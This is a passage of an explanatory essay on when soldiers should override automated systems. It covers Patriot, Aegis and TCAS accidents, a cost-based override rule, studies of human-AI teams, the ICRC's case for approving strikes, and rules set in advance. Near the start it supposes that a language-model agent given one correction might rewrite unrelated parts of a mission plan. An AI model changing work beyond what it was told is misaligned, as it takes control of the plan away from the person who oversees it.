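The swarm experiment with beacons fits this reasoning, because more human influence seemed to help only when the map was poor. The nine participants at MIT helped most in searching distant ground, where the planner was weak, and added nothing where it was strong.

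None of this shows how much today's soldiers should override today's planners or agents built on language models. The 2026 experiment with West Point cadets measured whether people took an AI's advice about a single aircraft, not whether their changes improved a plan for several vehicles. A language-model agent might also respond to a correction differently from the MIT planner. In OPS-USERS, the planner weighed an added task against the others by a fixed formula. An agent told to "keep a closer eye on the ford" may reinterpret the whole mission and change assignments the sergeant was happy with. A test of such agents would therefore have to record everything that changed after each correction, including parts of the plan the sergeant had not mentioned.

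## Accidents involving crews and automated systems

Investigators cannot rerun a real accident as they could a simulation, so they must rely on recordings, wreckage and people's memories. For a few accidents, their accounts are good enough to tell whether people intervened wrongly, failed to intervene, or misunderstood what the machine was about to do.

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

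The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent it an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The machine had misclassified the aircraft. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer (Shukla, 2026), nobody expected such missiles in that area.

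The Tornado's crew had set their IFF switches correctly, but the equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set.

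The crew could have waited, and the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that waits for a real anti-radiation missile to change course may not survive. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

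The crew's error was to accept a wrong classification, as their training and orders encouraged them to do. It is less clear whether they approved the launch or let an automatic one go ahead. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, but John Hawley, a US Army psychologist whose laboratory studied the incidents, links both fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to the Army's reliance on the system's automatic mode (*Patriot Wars*, 2017).

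The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, examined Patriot's performance over the whole war. It found that the system's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

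The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did damage. A crew that distrusted every alarm might have failed to intercept one of them.

### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

A few days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he believed to be an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the pilot attacked its radar in response.

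The machine therefore seems to have made the first mistake and the pilot the second. He misidentified a friendly unit. A fighter's warning equipment can alert the pilot that a radar is tracking him but may not show whose radar it is. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not cover what this pilot knew about the positions of friendly batteries, so it is impossible to judge how avoidable his mistake was.

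### How an order to get ready launched a missile

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, a precaution contributed to White's death.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could choose a target but not fire at it. The table shows how a battery would respond to a track it had classified as a ballistic missile.

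| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Waits for an operator to approve |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director, who controlled the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," because he wanted them prepared in case he decided to engage. In semi-automatic mode, the order would have done only that. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

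The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit. As it approached the place where the target should have been, it switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

The director had misunderstood the mode. Although he did not mean to start an attack, his order also fits the definition of an unneeded intervention, because the launchers would have stayed on standby without it. The precaution had put a person back in the loop, but the order that now released the missile sounded like a routine preparation.

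An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called it hindsight bias to conclude that the evidence had been sufficient at the time. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the pilot's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, also wanted no punishment.

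The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but made missile defence impractical, since a ballistic missile often arrives before the unit can get permission. The restriction did no harm in that war only because Patriot did not have to stop any more Iraqi ballistic missiles.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and weapons control. Aegis recorded its data, so the Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare them with what the crew had reported.

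| | What the system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, which civil aircraft use | Mode 2, a military mode, with a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The inquiry found a likely explanation for the IFF report. An operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airport in Bandar Abbas, which civil and military aircraft shared, and had not moved it as the airliner flew away, so he may have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground.

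The false descent is harder to explain. The inquiry suggested that once the crew believed they were facing an F-14, an operator unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, an error it called "scenario fulfillment". Later analysts proposed another cause. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who entered the old number would have seen that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

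The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire, during a gunfight with Iranian boats. The crew had radioed several warnings to the airliner and received no answer. The inquiry judged that he had acted prudently on the information he received, but might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat.

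The crew could therefore have caught the mistake, but the displays made this difficult. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the large screens did not show altitude. Someone had to read it from a smaller display and compare one reading with the next. Two readings 20 seconds apart would probably have shown the climb.

Identifying the aircraft and deciding whether to fire were the crew's job, so they did not override a decision by Aegis. They should have held their fire, but they shot because they believed each other's reports over correct data that nobody had checked.

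### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, the crew of another Aegis cruiser made almost the opposite mistake by relying on equipment that was not working. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot used his afterburners to escape, and the missile passed a plane's length or two behind him.

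U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident partly to poor cohesion in the group, a lack of training together, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not press their superiors hard enough when something looked wrong. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

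Both the ship's IFF equipment and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing. According to Shukla, the IFF failed and was reset five times in the five hours before the shooting, and the crew reported none of these failures up the chain of command. The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that they also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew labelled the two jets "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing that night.

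To illustrate the fault's effect with invented numbers, suppose ten friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile. If working IFF gets no reply from 1% of friendly aircraft, a silent track is friendly about one time in 11. If faulty IFF gets no reply from half of them, a silent track is friendly five times in six. A crew who do not know about the fault will treat silence as strong evidence of an attack when it is very weak evidence.

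Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him, including the condition of his equipment. They also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). But the captain had reason to be confused. The Houthis had responded to an American strike sooner than expected, commanders had given returning strike aircraft new defensive tasks, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land.

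Others could have stopped him. The group worked by what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless a superior forbids it, so the staff supervising the cruiser were in much the same position as an operator on the loop. Somebody on a voice circuit called, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the staff's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Shukla puts the second launch about 40 seconds after the first, so even a fairly quick order might have come too late to prevent it.

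There were two human errors here. The cruiser's crew acted on information from equipment they wrongly believed was working, and the staff then failed to step in.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their computers coordinate instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots carry them out.

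The aircraft were at the same height, about 36,000 feet, in Swiss-controlled airspace. The controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled some of his equipment. The German inquiry reconstructed what happened once he noticed the danger:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
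| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to either aircraft. The Boeing's crew reported their descent in the last seconds, but he did not hear them.

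If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. A normal TCAS instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If two aircraft start at the same altitude and one climbs while the other descends at that rate, they are 1,500 feet apart after 30 seconds. The gap would have been smaller here because the Tupolev was already starting to descend.

The controller's plan could also have worked. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so the Boeing would have passed that far above it if the Boeing had stayed level. The collision happened because one crew followed the machine's instruction while the other followed the controller's, which contradicted it.

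The Tupolev's crew overrode correct advice from a machine, but their manual gave them a reason to. It presented TCAS as an additional aid and gave more weight to the controller's instructions. The inquiry found that the international rules and the airlines' and manufacturers' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning 17 months earlier, when two Japanese airliners barely missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. In November 2003, the United Nations' aviation agency clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to manoeuvre even if a controller tells them otherwise.

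This rule works because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and the controller may not know what instructions it has issued. A similar rule for Patriot would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had already believed the system.

### What kind of error each was

| Case | Was the machine right? | Main human error |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No, it classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the wrong classification |
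| F-16, 2003 | No, Patriot mistakenly tracked a friendly fighter | The pilot mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No, it reported a missile that did not exist | Misunderstood the mode |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, though the display made this hard to see | Fired on reports that contradicted the data |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | No, IFF and the data link were unreliable | Relied on faulty equipment, then failed to stop the firing |
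| Überlingen, 2002 | Yes | Overrode correct advice |

The table simplifies the causes of these accidents. Each inquiry found several, and people contributed to most of the machine errors. For instance, engineers or officers chose the Patriot's criteria, and Gettysburg's crew failed to pass on what they knew about the IFF faults.

A broad definition of intervention can make these cases misleadingly suggest that people should interfere less. A launch order changes what the machine is about to do, so every mistaken launch order is literally an unneeded intervention. But the crew that shot down the Tornado followed the machine, while the Tupolev's crew went against it. Advice to trust the machine more might have saved the Tupolev and perhaps Flight 655, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Only Überlingen is a clear case of a person replacing a machine's correct decision with a worse one.

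Six accidents also can't show how often each error happens, or whether human intervention does more harm than good. Suppose crews step in 100 times, preventing 95 accidents and causing five. Investigators will write reports on the five and probably none on the other 95 interventions. The records are biased against machines in the same way, since a system that works correctly does not lead to an inquiry either.

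There are a few records of prevented accidents. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, according to Air Force Times. The Register (2004) quotes an account of a representative of Patriot's manufacturer bursting through a door and shouting "Don't shoot!" This may have stopped a launch against a friendly aircraft, but it is an anecdote, not an official finding. The best-known case is from September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's warning of American nuclear missiles to be false. His decision became widely known only in the 1990s.

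Armies lose useful warnings when nobody records near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot, in automatic mode, came close to hitting friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War. None of these aircraft was lost, and he writes that the Army left the war complacent and with unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, which it used again over Iraq in 2003.

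## Deciding when to step in

A lieutenant supervising an automated turret has to decide whether to step in while it is turning, before anyone knows whether its target is an enemy drone or a friendly helicopter. She doesn't have the months an inquiry can spend working out whether a crew should have trusted its machine, but she can estimate how likely the turret is to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do.

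### A rule for one decision

Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, given what the leader can see. *B* is the loss she averts by overriding a wrong decision, *H* is the harm she does by overriding a correct one, and *C* is what it costs her to step in at all, in time and attention. She should intervene when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H* + *C*

Suppose the lead truck starts a detour across a field. If the detour is a mistake, letting it continue will lose the platoon 40 minutes in the mud. If it is right, ordering the truck back to the road will lose 10 minutes. Either way, the order takes two minutes of the sergeant's time. If the lieutenant thinks there is a 30% chance of a mistake, she expects to lose 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes by leaving the truck alone and 0.7 × 10 + 2 = 9 minutes by ordering it back, so she orders it back. At 20%, the expected losses are 8 and 10 minutes, so she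 leaves it alone. If the sergeant is dealing with a second truck in trouble, his two minutes are worth more, and she might leave the detour alone even at 30%.

*B* and *H* are rough guesses in most real cases, but leaders probably misjudge *p* more often. They tend to ask whether they disagree with the machine, but they need to know how often they are right when they do.

### When a good critic makes things worse

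In a hypothetical case, a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. The leader objects to 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct decisions.

| | Machine wrong | Machine right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader objects | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Leader does not object | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

She catches 40 of the 50 errors but also objects to 190 correct decisions, so only about 17% of her 230 objections are right. If she acts on every objection, and each override of a correct decision produces a wrong one, she removes 40 errors and adds 190. The number of errors rises from 50 to 200, or from 5% to 20% of decisions.

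Ignoring *C*, overriding still pays if 40 × *B* is greater than 190 × *H*, so *B* has to be more than 4.75 times *H*. As with the sergeant's corrections to his planner, overriding pays less as the machine improves. In this table the leader is equally skilled throughout:

| Machine's decisions that are wrong | Leader's objections that are right | Overriding pays if *B* is more than |
|---|---|---|
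| 1% | 4% | 24.75 × *H* |
| 5% | 17% | 4.75 × *H* |
| 20% | 50% | 1 × *H* |
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 × *H* |

She can reduce errors by acting only on objections she feels sure of. Suppose she feels sure in 25 of the 40 cases where she is right and in 15 of the 190 where she is wrong. Overriding only in those cases would remove 25 errors and add 15, reducing the total from 50 to 40. This works only if she is more often right when she feels sure, which she can check by keeping a record of her objections in training.

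### A strike that can wait and a missile that cannot

Suppose the software on an armed drone identifies a parked lorry near the village as an enemy rocket launcher. Nothing suggests that it is about to fire or leave. If the software is wrong, a strike will kill civilians. If it is right and the lieutenant holds back, the drone has to watch the lorry for another ten minutes. If *B* is 50 times *H* and we ignore *C*, she should hold whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%.

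With the error rates in the constructed case, *p* is 17% if the reviewer objects, so she should hold the strike. If she has looked and does not object, *p* is 1.3% (10/770), and she can let the strike go ahead. If nobody has looked, *p* is 5%, and the drone should not fire. She is therefore well worth having here, even though she would quadruple the number of errors, because most of her errors are only delays.

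The numbers reverse when the threat is an incoming missile. Suppose a battery's computer reports a missile heading for a base, where it would kill 40 people, but a crew member thinks it is a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. *H* is then 20 times *B*, so the crew should veto the shot only if *p* is above 95%. Checking is also risky, because an interceptor that leaves 15 seconds late may miss.

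A leader should not conclude from speed alone that crews must always let missile defences fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced a supposed missile aimed at the battery itself, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. To illustrate with invented figures, if half of the alarms in those conditions are false, an objection is right 80% of the time. If a real missile would kill four of the battery's soldiers, *H* is twice *B* and the threshold is 67%, so the crew should hold fire.

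### Santoro's case against last-moment overrides

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that armies rely too much on last-moment overrides, which he calls the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. As the stakes rise, human judgment is more in demand but less reliable, because people have less time and worse information. They also cannot undo their mistakes.

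He expects the objection that soldiers notice things a machine misses, such as how a white van moves or what time of day it appears. He answers that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they are hunches shaped by fear and tiredness, they are no basis for a life-and-death decision. To the objection that some situations are too strange for a model trained on extensive operational data, he replies that there is little reason to expect one exhausted person to handle them better.

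He wants doctrine, law and rules of engagement to set the balance between missing attackers and killing civilians, so that nobody in the field has to. During the operation, people should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, and not intervene in its individual decisions.

Santoro argues persuasively for fixing *B* and *H* in the decision rule in advance. Two lieutenants in neighbouring sectors should not place different values on a civilian's life, and neither should have to work one out in ten seconds. The argument is weaker for *p*, because it depends on what is happening in front of the leader and no one can fix it in advance.

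In his answer about novelty, he also assumes that an override is a rival guess about the target, but often it is only a refusal to shoot yet. The lieutenant only needs to notice that neither she nor the software can identify the van, which is a good reason to wait if waiting adds little risk. Waiting is risky when a missile is incoming, so his answer holds up in that case.

Systemic failure can be hard to detect in time. Suppose a turret normally misidentifies 5% of its targets, and the lieutenant will switch it off after three mistakes in ten engagements. A working turret would make that many mistakes by chance only about 1% of the time, so false alarms are rare. But if a fault raises the error rate to 30%, she has only a 62% chance of seeing three mistakes in ten engagements, and by then the turret has fired at three wrong targets. It may also take days to learn that they were wrong. This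 kind of monitoring works better for frequent, harmless outputs, such as the turret's classifications of tracks it does not fire at. Even then, the person monitoring the turret can get bored if it rarely fails.

### What the leader knows that the machine does not

Santoro is probably right about operators who have no more information than the system, but operators often do have more. In the standard example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954, a formula may predict whether a man will go to the cinema better than any acquaintance can, until an acquaintance learns that the man has just broken his leg.

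The lieutenant might know a decisive fact that the software lacks, such as a villager's remark that the white van belongs to the midwife. An engineer could in principle have given the software a field for such reports, but she heard this one only four minutes ago, so the software doesn't have it yet. If the software accepts new information, she should enter the remark as well as veto the strike, because the drone will probably see the van again tomorrow.

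People do not always use extra information well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, covers judges who can depart from an algorithm's recommendation. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they picked out relevant signals from other information. The review also describes departures that led to longer sentences for black convicts, which suggests bias. In a laboratory study, people who saw the algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but still worse than the algorithm alone.

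Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a person and a machine together are right more often than either alone only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person's answer prevails over it. The proof assumes that the machine is the more accurate of the two and that nobody changes an answer on which both agree. Their condition is the decision rule with *B* equal to *H* and no *C*.

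They checked the idea on seven sets of medical diagnoses. Doctors first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, then decided. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctors right when they kept their answer against the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
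| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Bowel inflammation (capsule endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Doctors and AI together did better than either alone in the bottom three rows, where the doctors were already slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better, and when the doctors resisted it, they were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They did not design the studies as controlled tests of their theory, and several used a simulated AI. Counting correct diagnoses also treats every mistake as equally bad, which an army cannot do.

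### Whether their mistakes are independent

A second opinion adds most when it comes from different evidence. Suppose the odds that a van is hostile start out even, and software that examines drone video raises them to 4 to 1. The sergeant watches the same video and also arrives at 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both are reacting to the same blurred shape in the back of the van, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. One in five of the vans they both judge hostile would then be harmless, but a sergeant who treated the two judgments as independent would expect only one in 17.

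Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who make it. In the model, the effect of the machine's advice depends on overlap, the share of the machine's information that the person already has. With little overlap, even people who combine the evidence badly gain from the advice. With moderate overlap, they count the shared evidence twice, so a weak machine's advice makes their decisions worse and only a stronger machine's advice helps. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the machine decide alone. The model is not based on military data, but it suggests a practical question for the lieutenant to ask before she relies on the sergeant's agreement: what did he look at that the software did not?

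Experiments suggest that people and machines often make the same mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining human and AI judgment on ten datasets, where the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, a person sees the AI's advice and decides. In the other, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. The separate method was more accurate overall, mostly because the second person tended to confirm the AI's correct answers, while people who had already chosen an answer rarely changed it. But when the AI was wrong, people who answered on their own tended to choose the same wrong answer, so the separate method was worse at catching those errors.

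Showing people the machine's answer can also stop them from judging independently. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people got help from an AI on 122 questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but 61% adopted its suggestion when it was wrong. An approval step protects civilians mainly when the machine is wrong, and an operator who behaves like these participants would approve most of those errors.

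### The case for approving each strike

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, called on governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. Its case does not rest on people making fewer mistakes than machines. The proposal would stop an army from leaving a machine to choose which people to attack, but it does not ask for a person to approve every shot at an incoming rocket.

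One of its reasons is legal. An attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage expected. That advantage can change within minutes. Destroying a bridge, for example, matters less once the enemy has crossed it. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small block of flats, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. Legal principles give them little help in choosing. Small changes in the situation could also change the right answer, so an officer writing engagement criteria a month earlier could hardly have covered it.

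The ICRC's other reason is ethical. It holds that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to sensors and software, because this treats the victims as objects. Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for a ban since 2012, adds that a soldier can feel compassion and refuse to fire.

Better machines would not answer the ethical objection, because it does not depend on error rates. Having an operator press a button to approve each strike would not be enough either, because someone who approves a strike in half a second has not considered the victim in any sense that a family would recognise. Santoro could also reply that the officers who write the rules are people making decisions about life and death. That is true, but they decide about kinds of target, not about a particular vehicle such as the midwife's van.

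When a strike can wait, requiring a person's approval has little downside, and both sides could accept it if she has time and information of her own. They disagree most over fast attacks on targets with people in or near them. A cautious army could reduce that disagreement by not using autonomous weapons for such attacks.

### Experiments on people and AI together

The largest body of evidence is civilian. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with participants including doctors, students and online workers. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

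The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment the same AI accuracy led to opposite results on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

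Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so the performance losses they found mostly come from people approving or vetoing badly. Combinations of people and AI had losses on tasks that involved choosing between options, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. For a military leader, approving strikes is the first kind of task and drafting a plan with software is the second.

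The comparison somewhat understates how well the combinations did. The better of two measured scores is partly better by chance, so the standard they had to beat was slightly too high. The review also left out tasks that a person or a machine could not do alone, such as searching a collapsed building. The loss may also have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss.

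Newer evidence does not confirm that hope. In a review published in *AutoAnalysis* in October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory and may have other causes. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

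An army can compare a team of people and machines with people working alone when law or policy requires a person to decide. If the army is free to choose, it needs to know whether a person or the machine is better at that particular decision, and few armies publish such figures.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force published figures in 2025 and 2026 from its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. The trials gave software developers about two weeks to build planning tools, then compared the results with those of officers and airmen who direct air battles. The figures below come from the Air Force's accounts: Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*; the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025); and Henley (2026), *Human-machine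 teaming in battle management*.

| Trial | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | People with software decided in about a seventh of the time; the software's errors were on a par with people's |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Answers in under 10 seconds and 30 times as many options; accuracy on a par with people's |
| DASH 3 | Plan whole courses of action | Software took under a minute and people about 19; 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, against 48% of people's |

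In DASH 1, the teams worked without software first and then with it, on similar problems, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In DASH 2, software produced plans faster than people could check them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that some plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of using infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. A reviewer who spots that error can reject every plan that shares it, which takes far less time than reading all 300. The Department of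 War reports that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both examples support Santoro's preference for fixing the design.

The 97% figure from DASH 3 applies only to the best tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers put participants under stress, chose problems outside their normal training, and gave them about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data for it beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and the task was one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force could carry out.

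The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2. According to Henley, staff added weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure may therefore be too high for a day with bad weather.

The published DASH 3 results also compare software alone with people alone. They do not show how good the plans were after people corrected them, which is what a commander most needs to know. If the tool is wrong only 3% of the time and an officer objects at the rates in the constructed case, 11% of the objections will be right. An officer who knows more about the weather than the tool could do much better.

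Later trials have not filled the gap. After a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early data again showed faster decisions and that analysis was continuing. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a further trial but focuses mainly on how the Air Force and Space Force worked together and bought the software.

### Rules set in advance

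The lieutenant can make some decisions the night before, when she has time to discuss *B* and *H* with her captain. The ICRC's proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons are a useful starting list. They would limit what the weapons may attack, for how long, over what area and on what scale, and would require that a person be able to step in and switch them off.

A *stop condition* halts a machine without anyone having to decide. The trucks might stop if a person comes within 20 metres, and the turret might cease fire if its identification equipment fails. The turret's rule would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who did not know that their identification equipment was not working. But it would leave the platoon exposed if the enemy learned how to trigger it, so the platoon leader has to decide who may switch the turret back on.

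A *time window* limits how long a permission lasts. She could let the turret fire by itself from 0430 to 0530, while the trucks are in the lane and no friendly helicopter is due. A report that an attacker is using a white van should also expire, because by the next morning he may have changed vehicles, while the midwife will still be driving her white van.

A *geographic limit* needs a margin. If a drone's position reading may be off by 10 metres and the drone flies at 15 metres a second for two seconds before it can turn, it can end up 40 metres past the line. The commander should draw the line at least that far from a refugee camp.

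She also has to settle who may overrule whom. It often makes sense to let more people stop a machine than start it, because an unnecessary stop usually costs less than an unnecessary shot:

| Machine | Who may start it | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks in the lane | The sergeant | Any soldier |
| Armed drone near the village | The lieutenant, for each strike | The lieutenant, the sergeant, or any soldier who reports civilians |
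| Turret against drones | The lieutenant, for a fixed time and arc | The lieutenant or the sergeant |

Fewer people are allowed to stop the turret, because a mistaken stop could let an attacking drone through. The table also has to work when two orders conflict, as they did at Überlingen.

Rules like these will sometimes be wrong. If the attack slips by an hour, the turret will stop firing while the trucks are still in the lane. Each rule therefore needs a named person who can change it and who can be reached by radio at 0530.

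### When the machine overrules the person

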